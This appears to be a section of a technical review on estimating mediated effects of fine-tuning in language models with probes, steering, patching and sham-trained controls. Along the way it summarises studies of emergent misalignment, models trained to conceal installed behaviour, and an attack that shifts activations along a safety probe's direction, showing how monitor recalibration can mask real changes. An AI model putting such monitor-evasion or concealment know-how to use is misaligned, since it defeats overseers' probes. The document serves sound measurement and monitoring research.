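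For mediated effects, Meuleman and colleagues have the better case. A level shift distorts *a* but not *b*, so a probe could predict refusal equally well in both networks, and pass Welzel and colleagues' test, yet give an estimate of 0.20 when the true mediated effect is zero. That test would be adequate for a study that compared prompts within a single network.

Whether the items are parts or signs also affects the earlier example. If represented harm is the average of four separate components, each with its own probe, three can rise by 0.5 and one by 0.1 without any probe being faulty. The average has risen by 0.4, and the mediated effect is 0.16 if refusal depends on that average. But the researcher would need a reason for choosing those four components and weighting them equally, and could not use the factor model to test that choice.

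### Tests on language models so far

No published study seems to have fitted this kind of factor model to probes in a treated and an untreated network. The closest work is *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how base and instruction-tuned models represent personality traits. The base models appeared to contain trait information that a linear probe could read, but not directions organised like the human trait structure. Smaller instruction-tuned models behaved more in line with human data without a comparable reorganisation of those directions. In a mediation analysis, a gain in behaviour without a matching change in the measured geometry would look like a direct effect, although the effect might run through an internal change that was not measured.

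Most related work gives questionnaires to language models and compares their answers with people's. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls invariance a formal requirement for comparing average trait levels between people and models, and sets an equally strict standard for comparisons between models. Few comparisons so far have come close to meeting this requirement. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) could not run the multi-group test because none of the language models' data fitted a human personality model acceptably. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) ran the test on real and simulated respondents, but even the configural model fitted unacceptably (CFI = 0.894, RMSEA = 0.099), and the stricter models fitted worse.

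Instruments designed for language models do somewhat better. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found five factors that reappeared when the researchers split the data, although the overall fit fell short of the usual thresholds. They compared the factors using Tucker's coefficient, which for two sets of loadings λ and λ′ is

Σ λ_k λ′_k / √(Σ λ_k² × Σ λ′_k²)

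and counted values of at least 0.95 as equivalent. This is too lenient for probes. If three of four equal loadings stay at 1 and the fourth falls to 0.4, the coefficient is still 0.956. A researcher who used the fourth probe alone would then estimate a true *a* of 0.5 as −0.4, and a mediated effect of 0.20 as −0.16. If all the loadings fell by the same proportion, the coefficient would be exactly 1.

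*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects to using these tests to measure how well models simulate people. Human populations often fail invariance tests when compared with each other, and a model should not be expected to match people more closely than people match one another. This criticism is fair when invariance is used to score capability. It has less force when comparing a treated network with its untreated copy, because the two start out identical and the purpose is to find out whether a difference in scores reflects a difference in the mediator.

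Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit shows that measurement problems can directly affect mediation results. They asked 37 language models to answer 68 questionnaire items in the role of real Lithuanian employees, then compared the answers with the employees' own. The models' answers were too consistent and varied too little. They also produced significant mediated effects on four of seven paths where the human data showed none. Probes that share training labels could similarly agree too much, and a researcher who took that agreement as evidence of a well-measured mediator might be overconfident in the resulting mediated effect.

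## Crossing probes with models, and testing the mediator by intervention

Frozen probes can all drift together, and a factor model of their scores then shows nothing wrong. A researcher can get a further check by fitting another probe on the treated network and scoring the same prompts with both probes in both networks. Write P(g, k) for the average score in network g under probe k, where k is 0 for the frozen probe and 1 for the refit one. The four averages give

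model effect = the average of P(1, k) − P(0, k) over the two probes

probe effect = the average of P(g, 1) − P(g, 0) over the two networks

interaction = [P(1, 1) − P(0, 1)] − [P(1, 0) − P(0, 0)]

The model effect is the change in score when the network changes and the probe stays the same. The probe effect is the change in score when the probe changes and the network stays the same. The interaction is how much the difference in score between the networks depends on the probe.

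### Thirty role-playing models

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used this design to check a probe for truth. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer in character as each of 30 personas, among them Charles Darwin and HAL 9000, and wanted to know whether the model came to represent a character's false beliefs as true. Their frozen probe was a logistic regression that separates true statements from false ones. They refitted it on each fine-tuned model with the same training statements, then scored 14,400 other statements at layer 30:

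| | Frozen probe | Refit probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated network | −0.891 | −1.317 | −0.426 |
| Treated network | −1.242 | −1.606 | −0.364 |
| Difference | −0.351 | −0.289 | +0.062 |

The model effect is −0.320, the probe effect is −0.395, and the interaction is 0.062. The interaction is statistically significant across the personas, but only about a fifth the size of the model effect.

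The table also shows the risk of measuring each network with its own probe, which is probably what most people would do with a refit probe. The change from the top left cell to the bottom right is −0.715, more than twice the change measured with either probe alone, and about half of it comes from swapping the probe. In the refusal example, one point of score corresponds to 0.10 in the probability of refusal, so the estimated mediated effect would be −0.035 with the frozen probe, −0.029 with the refit probe, and −0.072 with each network's own probe.

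The result supports using the frozen probe in this case, because the two probes give nearly the same estimate of *a*. The refit probes were also almost parallel to the frozen one (cosine about 0.97), so light fine-tuning had not rotated the truth direction much at this layer.

It doesn't rule out a level shift. A linear probe's offset cancels when one compares two networks, so if Δh is the difference between their average activations, probe k registers a change of w_k·Δh, and

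interaction = (w₁ − w₀)·Δh

Two nearly parallel probes will usually produce a small interaction whatever Δh is. If fine-tuning had pushed every activation along w₀ for reasons unrelated to truth, both probes would have shown the same fall. Something like this may well have happened, since scores fell by 2.55 points on simple true statements and by 2.11 on absurdly false ones when the fine-tuned models also received the persona's system prompt. It is hard to see why playing Darwin would make a model represent both kinds as less true. Sturgeon and colleagues attribute such shifts in absolute scores to the chat format and base their conclusions on contrasts between kinds of statement.

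The average can also hide a change in loading. If the refit probe scored true statements higher and false ones lower in the treated network, the two interactions could cancel in the average, so it would be better to calculate the table separately for each class. The choice of layer is another concern. Sturgeon and colleagues report that a probe trained on plain text performs at chance on chat-formatted statements at layers 24 to 30. If the crossed comparison used chat-formatted statements, as their general procedure suggests, the two probes may have agreed while measuring little about truth.

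### Heavier training

The same paper includes treatments that turned the truth direction much further. One is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers, here medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. Another is a character-training method that combines preference training with self-descriptions written in character. The table scales scores so that the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one is at 1. It shows how far denials of historical atrocities rose towards "true" under emergent misalignment, and how much more the persona's false beliefs rose than other falsehoods on the same topics under character training.

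| Treatment and model | Cosine between probes | Rise with frozen probe | Rise with refit probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Emergent misalignment, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Character training, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

With *b* = 0.4, the two probes would give mediated effects of 0.21 and 0.06 for Qwen3-8B, and of 0.02 and 0.08 for character training. The frozen probe gives the larger estimate in the first three rows and the smaller in the last, so neither probe reliably gives the more conservative estimate. When Sturgeon and colleagues kept the frozen probe's direction but reset its scale using true and false statements in the character-trained model, the rise became 0.39, larger than with either probe. The layer also matters, since at layer 56, which these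 Llama figures use, even ordinary persona fine-tuning left an average cosine of only 0.82.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tested frozen probes on models trained on synthetic documents, which describe an invented world to install particular beliefs. On the untreated Qwen3-14B, the probes told real entities from fictional ones with an AUROC of 0.84. This fell to 0.65 after training on the documents, then rose to 0.75 after a further stage that taught the models to conceal the behaviour the documents had installed. When the researchers trained the adapter on the base model and then added it to the chat model, AUROC was 0.75 after the document stage and 0.83 after the concealment stage. On Llama 3.3 70B, AUROC never fell below 0.80.

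A fall in AUROC from 0.84 to 0.65 means that about 61% of the class separation is gone. If a lower loading were the only cause, a true *a* of 0.5 would appear as −0.42, and a mediated effect of 0.20 as −0.17. But this treatment also changed what the probe is supposed to measure. The treated Qwen models favoured "real" for invented names far more often than the untreated model did, on prompts such as "Is Orrenhaus Labs real or fictional? It is". The probe may therefore be correctly detecting a change in the models, which would account for some of the fall in AUROC.

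On Llama, by contrast, the gap between real and fictional entities on the same completion test shrank from 86.5 to 50.3 percentage points, while the frozen probes' AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. The AUROC therefore barely reflected a large change in how the model treated these entities.

### What a good refit shows

Refitting the probe can show that a property is still decodable after treatment, but not that the network uses it. The labels usually describe the prompt, so a probe can often predict the labels from the wording alone.

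In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) show how easily this can happen. They sampled ten answers to each question from five Qwen2.5 models and trained probes to predict, before the model began to answer, whether the answers would disagree. These labels describe the network's behaviour rather than the prompt, so probes trained on them should be less vulnerable to surface cues. On factual questions, most of the probes became informative after only about 5% of the layers.

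A classifier that saw only weighted word counts from the question did at least as well as the probe at that first informative layer in 12 of 24 combinations of model and question set, including 9 of the 11 with factual questions. On grade-school arithmetic, the probe did better in all four combinations. At their best layers, the probes beat the word-count classifier in all 24, but the researchers had excluded combinations where they didn't. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the early signals are not evidence that the network has computed anything about its own recall.

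A refit probe that responds only to the wording can hide a mediated effect. Both networks receive the same words, so the probe's scores would be about equal in both. *a* would then be near zero however much the treatment had changed represented harm, and in the refusal example the researcher would count the whole 0.30 as a direct effect.

A refit probe also has its own scale. Suppose the scores of each class follow normal curves with the same spread, the classes are equally common, and the researcher fits a logistic regression without a penalty on large weights. Its score is then the log-odds that a prompt is harmful, and the two class averages lie

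d′²

points apart. With a separation of d′ = 2, typical harmless and harmful prompts score −2 and 2, as in the refusal example. If fine-tuning reduces the noise by a fifth and changes nothing else, d′ rises to 2.5, the gap grows to 6.25 points, and the typical harmful prompt scores 3.1. Using the old loading, the researcher would estimate *a* as 0.28 and find a mediated effect of 0.11 when the true effect is zero. The refit probe is more accurate than the old one, and that is exactly why its scores have spread out.

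### Giving both networks the same dose

To find out whether a network uses a state, a researcher has to change the state and observe the behaviour. In an equal-dose test, they add the same vector, α times the supposed harm direction, to both networks at the same layer and compare the change in refusals. In network g,

change in refusals = b_g s_g α

where s_g is how much one unit of the vector raises the mediator in that network. The regressions assume that a point of probe score represents the same amount of the mediator in both networks. This test replaces that assumption with another, that the same vector raises the mediator equally in both (s₀ = s₁). For a lightly fine-tuned copy, that seems reasonable. If it is wrong, a network in which the vector has half the usual effect on the mediator, and the mediator twice the usual effect on refusal, would pass.

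The ceiling on refusal rates can make two networks look different even when the dose affects their log-odds of refusal equally. Suppose the dose adds 1 to the log-odds in both networks. The untreated network's refusal rate rises from 60% to 80%, while the treated network's rises from 90% to 96%. A researcher who compares percentage points will conclude that refusal depends on represented harm about a third as much after treatment. Comparing log-odds avoids this error, as does choosing prompts that the two networks refuse equally often before the dose.

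A more basic limitation is that the test concerns only *b*, so both networks can respond identically to the dose even if a level shift has inflated the estimate of *a*.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, come close to an equal-dose test. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give wrong financial advice, which raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated prompts from zero to 40%. From the sparse-autoencoder features whose activity had changed most, they kept 20 that met two conditions. Steering the untreated network along the feature had to produce misaligned answers, and steering the treated network the other way had to reduce them.

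This is better evidence that the features matter in both networks than any probe score. It doesn't show how *b* differs between them, because the researchers pushed the networks in opposite directions and tuned the strength for each feature to get the largest effect that left the text coherent. They also kept only features that work in both networks, which excludes any feature that training gave a new role, such as the backtracking direction that affected a distilled Llama but not its base model.

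### Holding the proxy still during training

Another approach is to repeat the treatment while holding the proxy fixed. The remaining change in the outcome is an estimate of the direct effect. This doesn't require an estimate of *b*, so the researcher no longer has to assume that nothing else influences both the mediator and the outcome.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, did this for a strange form of transfer between models. A teacher model whose system prompt makes it love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on the numbers comes to prefer owls as well. The researchers took a fixed set of questions with candidate answers and recorded the log-probability ℓ that the student gave each answer. Their proxy is

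drift = w·(ℓ_now − ℓ_start)

where the weights w come from comparing the untreated model's answers under owl-loving and neutral system prompts. During training they added a penalty whenever the drift left a narrow band around zero. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three training runs:

| Behaviour | Before training | Ordinary training | Proxy held still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names owls | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
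| Names whales | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Names dogs | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| Gives malicious responses | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |

The students still learned the number task almost perfectly, so the penalty had not just stopped them from learning. If we read the last row as a mediation analysis, the total effect is 29.5 percentage points, of which 6.4 are direct and 23.1, or 78%, pass through the mediator. For owls, the mediated share is 98%. These shares are rough because the runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points for owls under ordinary training.

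The method still depends on invariance, because keeping the proxy constant keeps the mediator constant only if the probe hasn't changed. If the intercept rises by Δτ while the loading stays at λ, a constant average score requires the mediator to move by −Δτ/λ. In the refusal example with a one-point rise, the penalty would push represented harm down from 1 to 0.75. This would lower the refusal rate by 0.10, canceling the direct effect of 0.10, so the rate would stay at 60%. The researcher would conclude that all 0.30 is mediated, which is the same bias that the regressions have with this probe.

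Liu and colleagues acknowledge a different problem in their control runs, where the fall in the behaviour was not specific to the intended direction. In a separate set of owl runs, ordinary training led to an owl preference of 15.4%, and holding the proxy fixed reduced it to 2.0%. Constraining a random direction perpendicular to the proxy left the preference at 13.0%, but constraining a probe built with shuffled animal labels reduced it to 2.6%. Constraining the shuffled probe also removed about three quarters of the drift along the real one, so the two may overlap. Either way, a researcher who had used the shuffled probe as the proxy would have found a mediated share nearly as large.

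The proxy is also very close to the outcome. It measures the probability the model assigns to certain answers about animals, and the outcome is which animals the model names. Keeping those probabilities from changing largely prevents the outcome from changing, whatever happens inside the network. A probe on middle-layer activations would be a fairer test of an internal mediator.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu instead repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on any movement of their 20 internal features in the direction associated with misalignment. After one pass through the data, the strongest penalty reduced misaligned answers from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. When they also froze the layers after the penalised one, misaligned answers fell from 38% to 3% with little loss of coherence. A researcher would estimate from these reductions that the features mediate over 90% of the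 effect of fine-tuning on misalignment.

With more training passes, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. The estimate of the direct effect therefore grows with training length, even though the features and data stay the same. Constrained training produces a new network, which may produce the outcome through a mechanism that played no part in the original treatment's effect. The direct effect in this new network can be larger than in the network the researcher wanted to explain.

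Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three reasons why misalignment returned. The features may have changed their meaning, other features at the same layer may have taken over, or later layers may have learned to work around the penalty. Misalignment also returned when the later layers were frozen, so it does not require changes there. They searched again and found other features at the same layer that could steer the behaviour, and penalising these as well kept misalignment lower.

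They therefore favour the explanation that other features took over. They think a change in the old features' meaning is less likely because the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, but this is weak evidence, since Galichin and colleagues found good reconstruction in networks where many of the active features had changed. The newly found features fit either explanation, because a representation that had drifted from the old dictionary entries would also show up in new ones. If the old features did change their meaning, the penalty held the wrong quantity fixed and the mediated share was larger than it appeared.

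### Moving activations between the networks

Patching needs no probe at all. The researcher runs both networks on the same prompt, copies some activations from one into the other, and lets the rest of the network run. Copying the untreated network's activations into the treated one estimates

E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

directly, provided that the copied activations carry the mediator and nothing else that matters. Instead of assuming that a probe works equally well in both networks, the researcher assumes that the receiving network can use activations from the other one.

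Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, copied activations in the opposite direction. They studied Llama-7B and versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic. The task was to read where seven objects are ("The apple is in Box F") and complete "Box F contains the". Fine-tuning had raised accuracy on this task from 66% to 82%. In the untreated network, they found 72 attention heads that together reproduce its performance. Some find the position of the right object, others pass this position on, and the rest use it to retrieve the object. The same heads recovered 88% to 89% of the fine-tuned networks' accuracy.

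To find where the improvement came from, they copied the output of one group of heads at a time from a fine-tuned network into the original. Copying only the output of the heads that fetch the object brought the original up to the fine-tuned network's accuracy. Copying only the output of the heads that pass on the position also produced a large gain. The two groups' shares of the improvement add up to more than 100% because one group feeds the other, so a researcher who treated them as separate mediators and added their effects would count some of the improvement twice.

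Copying in this direction estimates E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))], which uses the untreated network's response to the mediator. The two versions of the effect differ if *b* differs between the networks. If *b* were 0.4 in the treated network and 0.2 in the untreated one, a change of 0.5 in represented harm would give an effect of 0.20 using the treated network's response and 0.10 using the untreated network's. Both are valid, but a researcher should report which one they estimated.

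Prakash and colleagues remark that the fine-tuned networks could have encoded the information differently, but the activations turned out to be compatible. They observed this on one task, in a few descendants of one model. Under the rotations of 17° to 35° that Tsatsos found, a copied activation might represent something else in the receiving network, or nothing. The patch could then fail to change refusals even though the mediator matters, or it could disrupt the network so badly that refusals fall for reasons unrelated to the mediator. Checking that the text stays coherent and that patched harmless prompts still get ordinary answers helps detect this disruption.

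The harder choice is how much to copy. Ustaomeroglu and Qu took a network in which misalignment had returned and replaced its whole state at layer 20 with the untreated network's, for every token it generated. Misalignment disappeared, and incoherence and refusals did not increase. The behaviour therefore depends on something present by layer 20, but we can't tell which feature carries it, because the patch replaced all of them. Copying the entire state at the last layer would always recover the whole effect, and would make any supposed mediator there look like a complete explanation.

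A patch that copies less of the activation can depend on the probe again. For example, a researcher could move the treated network's activation along the frozen probe's weights until the probe score matches the untreated network's. In the refusal example with a one-point level shift, harmful prompts score 5 in the treated network and 2 in the untreated one. If the weights are parallel to the harm direction, closing this gap lowers represented harm by 0.75 instead of 0.5, and refusals fall by 0.30 instead of 0.20. This narrow patch therefore has the same bias as the regressions. A broader patch avoids that bias but includes effects that don't come from the mediator.

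### A sham-trained network as the comparison

None of these interventions separates the drift that any training would cause from drift specific to the treatment. To separate them, the researcher can train a third copy of the network on neutral data, with the same number of steps, learning rate, adapter and prompt format as the treated network, and compare the treated network with this sham-trained copy.

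If the loadings are equal and the sham training leaves the mediator alone, the difference in average scores is

λ(μ₁ − μ₀) + (τ₁ − τ_s)

where τ_s is the intercept in the sham-trained network. Suppose the refusal probe's intercept rises by 1 point, and that any fine-tuning of this length would raise it by 0.6. The comparison leaves an error of 0.4 points, so the estimated mediated effect is 0.24 rather than 0.30, against a true value of 0.20.

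Comparing the treated network with a sham-trained one also reduces the error caused by a general loss of loading. Suppose training of any kind lowers the loading from 4 to 3.5, and the true value of *a* is 0.5. Comparing the treated network with the untreated one gives *a* = 0.31, while comparing it with the sham-trained one gives 0.44. The corresponding estimates of the mediated effect are 0.125 and 0.175.

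The sham data should resemble the treatment data in everything except what is supposed to move the mediator. Liu and colleagues define a good version of this in their theoretical appendix. Two students start from the same weights, follow the same schedule, and learn from number sequences generated by the same teacher model, but the teacher has the special system prompt for only one of them. The right sham data for refusal training are less obvious. General instructions would probably leave most of the error, as Shire and Kim's fine-tunes suggest. Sham data that mention harmful topics without teaching refusal would remove more of it, but might also raise represented harm. If they raised it by 0.2, the comparison would give *a* = 0.3 and a mediated effect of 0.12.

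As a related control, Sturgeon and colleagues trained Ada Lovelace characters with the same settings and number of examples as their misaligned models. With 7,049 examples, the truth score on Llama rose by 0.17 for the character and by 0.44 for the misaligned model, so the amount of training doesn't explain all of the misaligned model's rise. But character data are not neutral, and the two rises come from different statements (the persona's false beliefs for the character, and falsehoods about historical atrocities for the misaligned model), so subtracting one from the other would not give a corrected estimate of *a*.

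With 4,000 examples, the character's figure was −0.03 instead of 0.17. If *b* = 0.4, using the shorter run as the sham instead of the longer one would change the estimated mediated effect by 0.08. A researcher should therefore match the length of training exactly and train several sham copies, because a single copy would add its own random drift to the estimate.

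## Correcting the proxy, and what correction can erase

A sham-trained copy removes only the drift it shares with the treated network. A researcher can also try to correct the proxy itself, and people who maintain safety monitors have tested several ways to do this. The mildest correction changes only the threshold at which a probe flags a prompt, while the most thorough ones replace the activations the probe reads. All of these corrections aim to keep a monitor working after a model update, but one that succeeds can still remove the change in the mediator that a researcher wanted to measure.

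### Re-setting the threshold

Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and chose a new threshold that 1% of the prompts reached. They kept the same probe and needed no new labels. In all nine cases from the first half of their study, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

The new threshold restores the false alarm rate but not the detection rate. In the Mistral update with the largest rise in scores, the probe flagged 40% of harmful prompts before the update. After the update, it flagged 79% with the old threshold and 35% with the new one. Suppose a researcher uses the flag as the proxy, and the network is 40 percentage points more likely to refuse a flagged prompt than an unflagged one. The estimated mediated effect is then about 0.16 with the old threshold and −0.02 with the new one. By using the old threshold,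 the researcher assumes that none of the rise in scores on harmless prompts was drift; by using the new one, that all of it was.

Shire and Kim also tried a version that uses unlabelled traffic instead of harmless prompts. It sets the new threshold so that the same share of traffic reaches it after the update as reached the old threshold before. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, because harmful prompts made up most of the traffic above the threshold.

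In a mediation analysis, both networks receive the same prompts, so the mix cannot change. But the method makes the flagged share equal in both networks, so on the prompts used to set the threshold, the researcher would find *a* = 0 whatever the treatment did.

### Re-standardising the activations

Shire and Kim's probes standardise each coordinate of the activation before weighting it:

z_j = (h_j − m_j) / s_j

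Here m_j and s_j are the coordinate's mean and standard deviation on the training prompts in the old model. Re-standardising recalculates both in the new model and keeps the weights, offset and threshold unchanged. With the original training prompts, half of them harmful, this brought the false-positive rate to between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. Updating only the means achieved about three quarters of the improvement.

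The result depends heavily on the reference prompts. When only 1% of them were harmful, the false-positive rate rose to between 5 and 10 times its target in seven cases and to more than 20 times in the other two. The refusal example shows why. On a balanced set, the probe's average score is 0, with typical harmless prompts scoring −2 and typical harmful ones 2. If a researcher re-centres the treated network on harmless prompts alone, their typical score rises to 0 and that of harmful prompts rises to 4. Even if the treatment changed nothing, the researcher would estimate *a* as 0.5 and report a mediated effect of 0.20.

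Using balanced prompts for both networks avoids this error but removes part of any true effect. Suppose the probe is invariant and represented harm on the harmful prompts rises from 1 to 1.5. The two classes then score −2 and 4 in the treated network. Re-centring subtracts their average, 1, from every score, which leaves the harmful prompts at 3. The estimate of *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the mediated effect from 0.20 to 0.10. Rescaling can remove the rest of the effect. If the spread of the scores came entirely from the gap between the classes, rescaling would shrink that gap from 6 points back to 4, and *a* would be zero.

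### Mapping treated activations back

A more ambitious correction translates the treated network's activations into those of the untreated network, so that the frozen probe can read them. The researcher runs the same prompts through both networks and records the activations h₀ and h₁, with averages m₀ and m₁. The mapped activation is

h̃ = m₀ + A(h₁ − m₁)

and the probe's score is w·h̃ + b₀. The methods differ in how they choose the matrix A. Both start from two sums over the prompts:

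C = Σ (h₀ − m₀)(h₁ − m₁)ᵀ

G = Σ (h₁ − m₁)(h₁ − m₁)ᵀ

Ridge regression minimises the squared distance between h̃ and h₀ plus a penalty ρ times the sum of A's squared entries. The solution is

A = C(G + ρI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The orthogonal Procrustes method minimises the same distance but allows A only to rotate or reflect, so it preserves all lengths and angles. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) gives the standard solution: factor C by singular value decomposition as UDVᵀ and take

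A = UVᵀ

That study does not subtract the averages, but *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) subtracts each network's own average, as in the formula for h̃. It then moves the classifier into the other network's coordinates and adjusts the offset so that the averages still match. Moving the activations instead would give the same scores.

Duan fitted one map per model, update and layer, using unlabelled prompts separate from the test prompts. Of 216 combinations, 111 needed repair, and the maps repaired all of them. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, a lenient rule that the results usually exceeded by a wide margin. The personal-information probes, for example, had an original AUROC of 0.855 and lost 0.13 to 0.15, and the maps brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861. Random rotations and maps fitted to shuffled pairs of prompts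 made the probes much worse.

The map that restored Dingeto's drifted probes worked in all nine cases tested. Rotation could make only half of the repair, and the rest required a further change of rank roughly 16 to 64, meaning it acted on that many dimensions of the activation.

Results were less encouraging in an anonymous submission, summarised by Shire and Kim, that carried probes through the training stages of OLMo-3 and Qwen3 models. Alignment closed much of the gap to a refit probe, but sometimes fell short of the refit probe or did worse than using the original probe unchanged.

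Shire and Kim themselves fitted both kinds of map on stored harmless prompts and kept the old threshold. AUROC stayed within Duan's limits in every case, as it had without any repair. But the false-positive rate often missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5:

| Group of nine cases | Off target with ridge | Off target with Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the study | 9 | 6 |
| Second half of the study | 9 | 4 |
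| Their own fine-tunes | 9 | 3 |

### Why the repair results are compatible

Duan counted a repair as successful if the scores were in roughly the right order, while Shire and Kim also required the highest harmless scores to be in the right place. A map can meet the first requirement and fail the second. For example, suppose it leaves the average harmless score unchanged but moves every score 20% closer to it. AUROC stays the same, but a threshold that was 2.33 standard deviations above the average is now 2.91 above it, and the false-positive rate falls from 1% to about 0.2%.

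The same map would distort a mediation analysis. It reduces the refusal probe's loading from 4 to 3.2, so harmful prompts with M = 1.5 score 2.8 instead of 4. The researcher then estimates *a* as 0.2 rather than 0.5 and the mediated effect as 0.08 rather than 0.20.

Ridge maps are likely to cause this kind of shrinkage, because regression predictions vary less than the values they predict and the penalty narrows them further. Shire and Kim considered this explanation, but they had recorded a prediction of how much each map would narrow the scores, and it failed. In a separate comparison, which map worked better also depended on how strongly they had regularised the probe.

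The probes in these studies had also degraded by different amounts before correction. Dingeto's probes had fallen to near chance in small networks that were still training, so a rotation was too restrictive. Shire and Kim's probes still ranked prompts well, so a flexible map could improve the ranking only slightly and could disturb the scale of the scores. Estimating *a* requires both the order and the scale of the scores, and no single map in these studies reliably preserved both.

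### Describing prompts by their similarity to reference examples

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. They choose k reference examples, a₁ to a_k, and describe each prompt x by its angle to each of them:

r(x) = [s(h(x), h(a₁)), …, s(h(x), h(a_k))]

s(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (|u| |v|))

The probe then takes these k angles as input instead of the activation. Bakker and Louizos call the references "anchors", but not in the psychometric sense, because nobody assumes that the mediator stays the same on them. The "local" version uses one layer, while the "global" version joins the activations from several layers into one vector before calculating the angles.

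They trained probes on XSTest and tested this on two Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The reference activations came from the original model. The table gives the range of AUROC losses, in percentage points, across four kinds of fine-tuning.

| Model | Standard probe | Local angles | Global angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.0 to 7.4 | 3.3 to 4.2 |
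| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 to 8.1 | 6.5 to 13.0 | 0.1 to 1.2 |

The global version clearly held up best, but its AUROC started so close to the maximum that a small drop can mean a large loss of class separation. In the smaller model, a fall from 99.3% to 95.7% means a loss of about 30% of the separation. If a lower loading were the only cause, a true *a* of 0.5 would be estimated as 0.05, and a mediated effect of 0.20 as 0.02. In the larger model, a fall from 99.5% to 99.2% would lower the estimate of the same *a* to about 0.40.

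The researcher must also decide whether to re-run the reference examples through the treated network. In theory this should help, because if all activations rotate together, re-running the examples leaves every angle unchanged. In practice it often helped the local version, especially in the larger model, but made little difference to the global version or made it worse.

Both choices of reference cause problems for mediation. In a network with two-dimensional activations (1, M), a harmful prompt at M = 1 is 45° from a single harmless reference example at M = 0. If the treatment raises M by 0.5 on both, the angle from the old reference activation grows to 56°, which correctly corresponds to M = 1.5. But a level shift of the same size and direction would give the same angle. With the re-run reference, the angle shrinks to 30°, which corresponds to M = 0.57 on the old scale. The researcher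 would then estimate *a* as −0.43 and the mediated effect as −0.17, when the true mediated effect is 0.20.

### How alignment can erase the effect

The mapping methods share a more basic difficulty, which would remain even if they preserved the scale perfectly. Suppose the treatment adds the same vector Δ to the activation on every prompt, so that h₁ = h₀ + Δ and m₁ = m₀ + Δ. Then

h₁ − m₁ = (h₀ + Δ) − (m₀ + Δ) = h₀ − m₀

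h̃ = m₀ + (h₁ − m₁) = h₀

The first line shows that the centred activations are identical in the two networks, so A = I fits perfectly. The second line uses that value of A. Every mapped activation then equals the untreated one, so any probe will give it the untreated score, and the estimate of *a* is zero.

This is the right answer if Δ is drift unrelated to harm. But if Δ = 0.5d, where d is the harm direction, the treatment has raised represented harm by 0.5 on every prompt. The mediated effect is then 0.20, but the researcher reports zero and attributes the whole effect of 0.30 to the direct path. The calculation is the same in both cases because it doesn't use the direction of Δ.

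The shift does not have to be constant for the average to disappear. On the prompts used to fit the map, h₁ − m₁ averages zero by definition, so h̃ averages m₀ for any matrix A. The average score of a linear probe on those prompts must then equal its average in the untreated network. This applies to ridge and Procrustes maps alike, including maps that fit badly. Re-centring the scores has the same result. If P̄₀ and P̄₁ are the average scores in the two networks, the re-centred score is

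P̃ = P₁ − (P̄₁ − P̄₀)

and its average is P̄₀. A Procrustes map without centring can only rotate the activations, so it may remove part of a shift but generally not all of it.

Fitting the map on separate prompts does not solve the problem if the treatment also raises the mediator on those prompts. Suppose half of the fitting prompts are harmful, and M rises from 1 to 1.5 on those and stays at 0 on the rest. Centring alone removes half of the effect, as it did with re-standardising. A map that can also stretch and shrink activations can remove the other half by reducing the gap between harmful and other prompts from 1.5 back to 1. A map that makes the two networks agree more closely can therefore erase more of the effect.

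Fitting the map on harmless prompts alone avoids this but provides little information about the harm direction. Even if the treatment changed nothing, a ridge map would multiply the activation along a direction with total squared variation g by g/(g + ρ) (exactly so for the principal directions of G). Harmless prompts may vary little in represented harm, so g could be small along the harm direction. If g = ρ, the loading falls from 4 to 2. Harmful prompts at M = 1.5 then score 1 instead of 4, and the estimate of *a* is −0.25.

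No published study seems to have made this argument about mediated effects or tested it on a treatment whose mediated effect was known. Shire and Kim ran the closest experiment, for security reasons. They added a multiple of the probe's direction to every activation, which moved all the scores by up to three standard deviations. Re-setting the threshold brought the false-positive rate back to its target at every size of shift. Re-standardising gave the same rate as without the shift, apart from rounding. They also trained small adapters to produce such a shift inside the model, and re-setting the threshold worked there too.

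These results are successes for a monitor under attack. But a treatment that raised represented harm equally on every prompt could produce the same scores, and the same repairs would hide that increase. The experiment doesn't show that this happened, because nobody established whether the added vector changed what the network represented.

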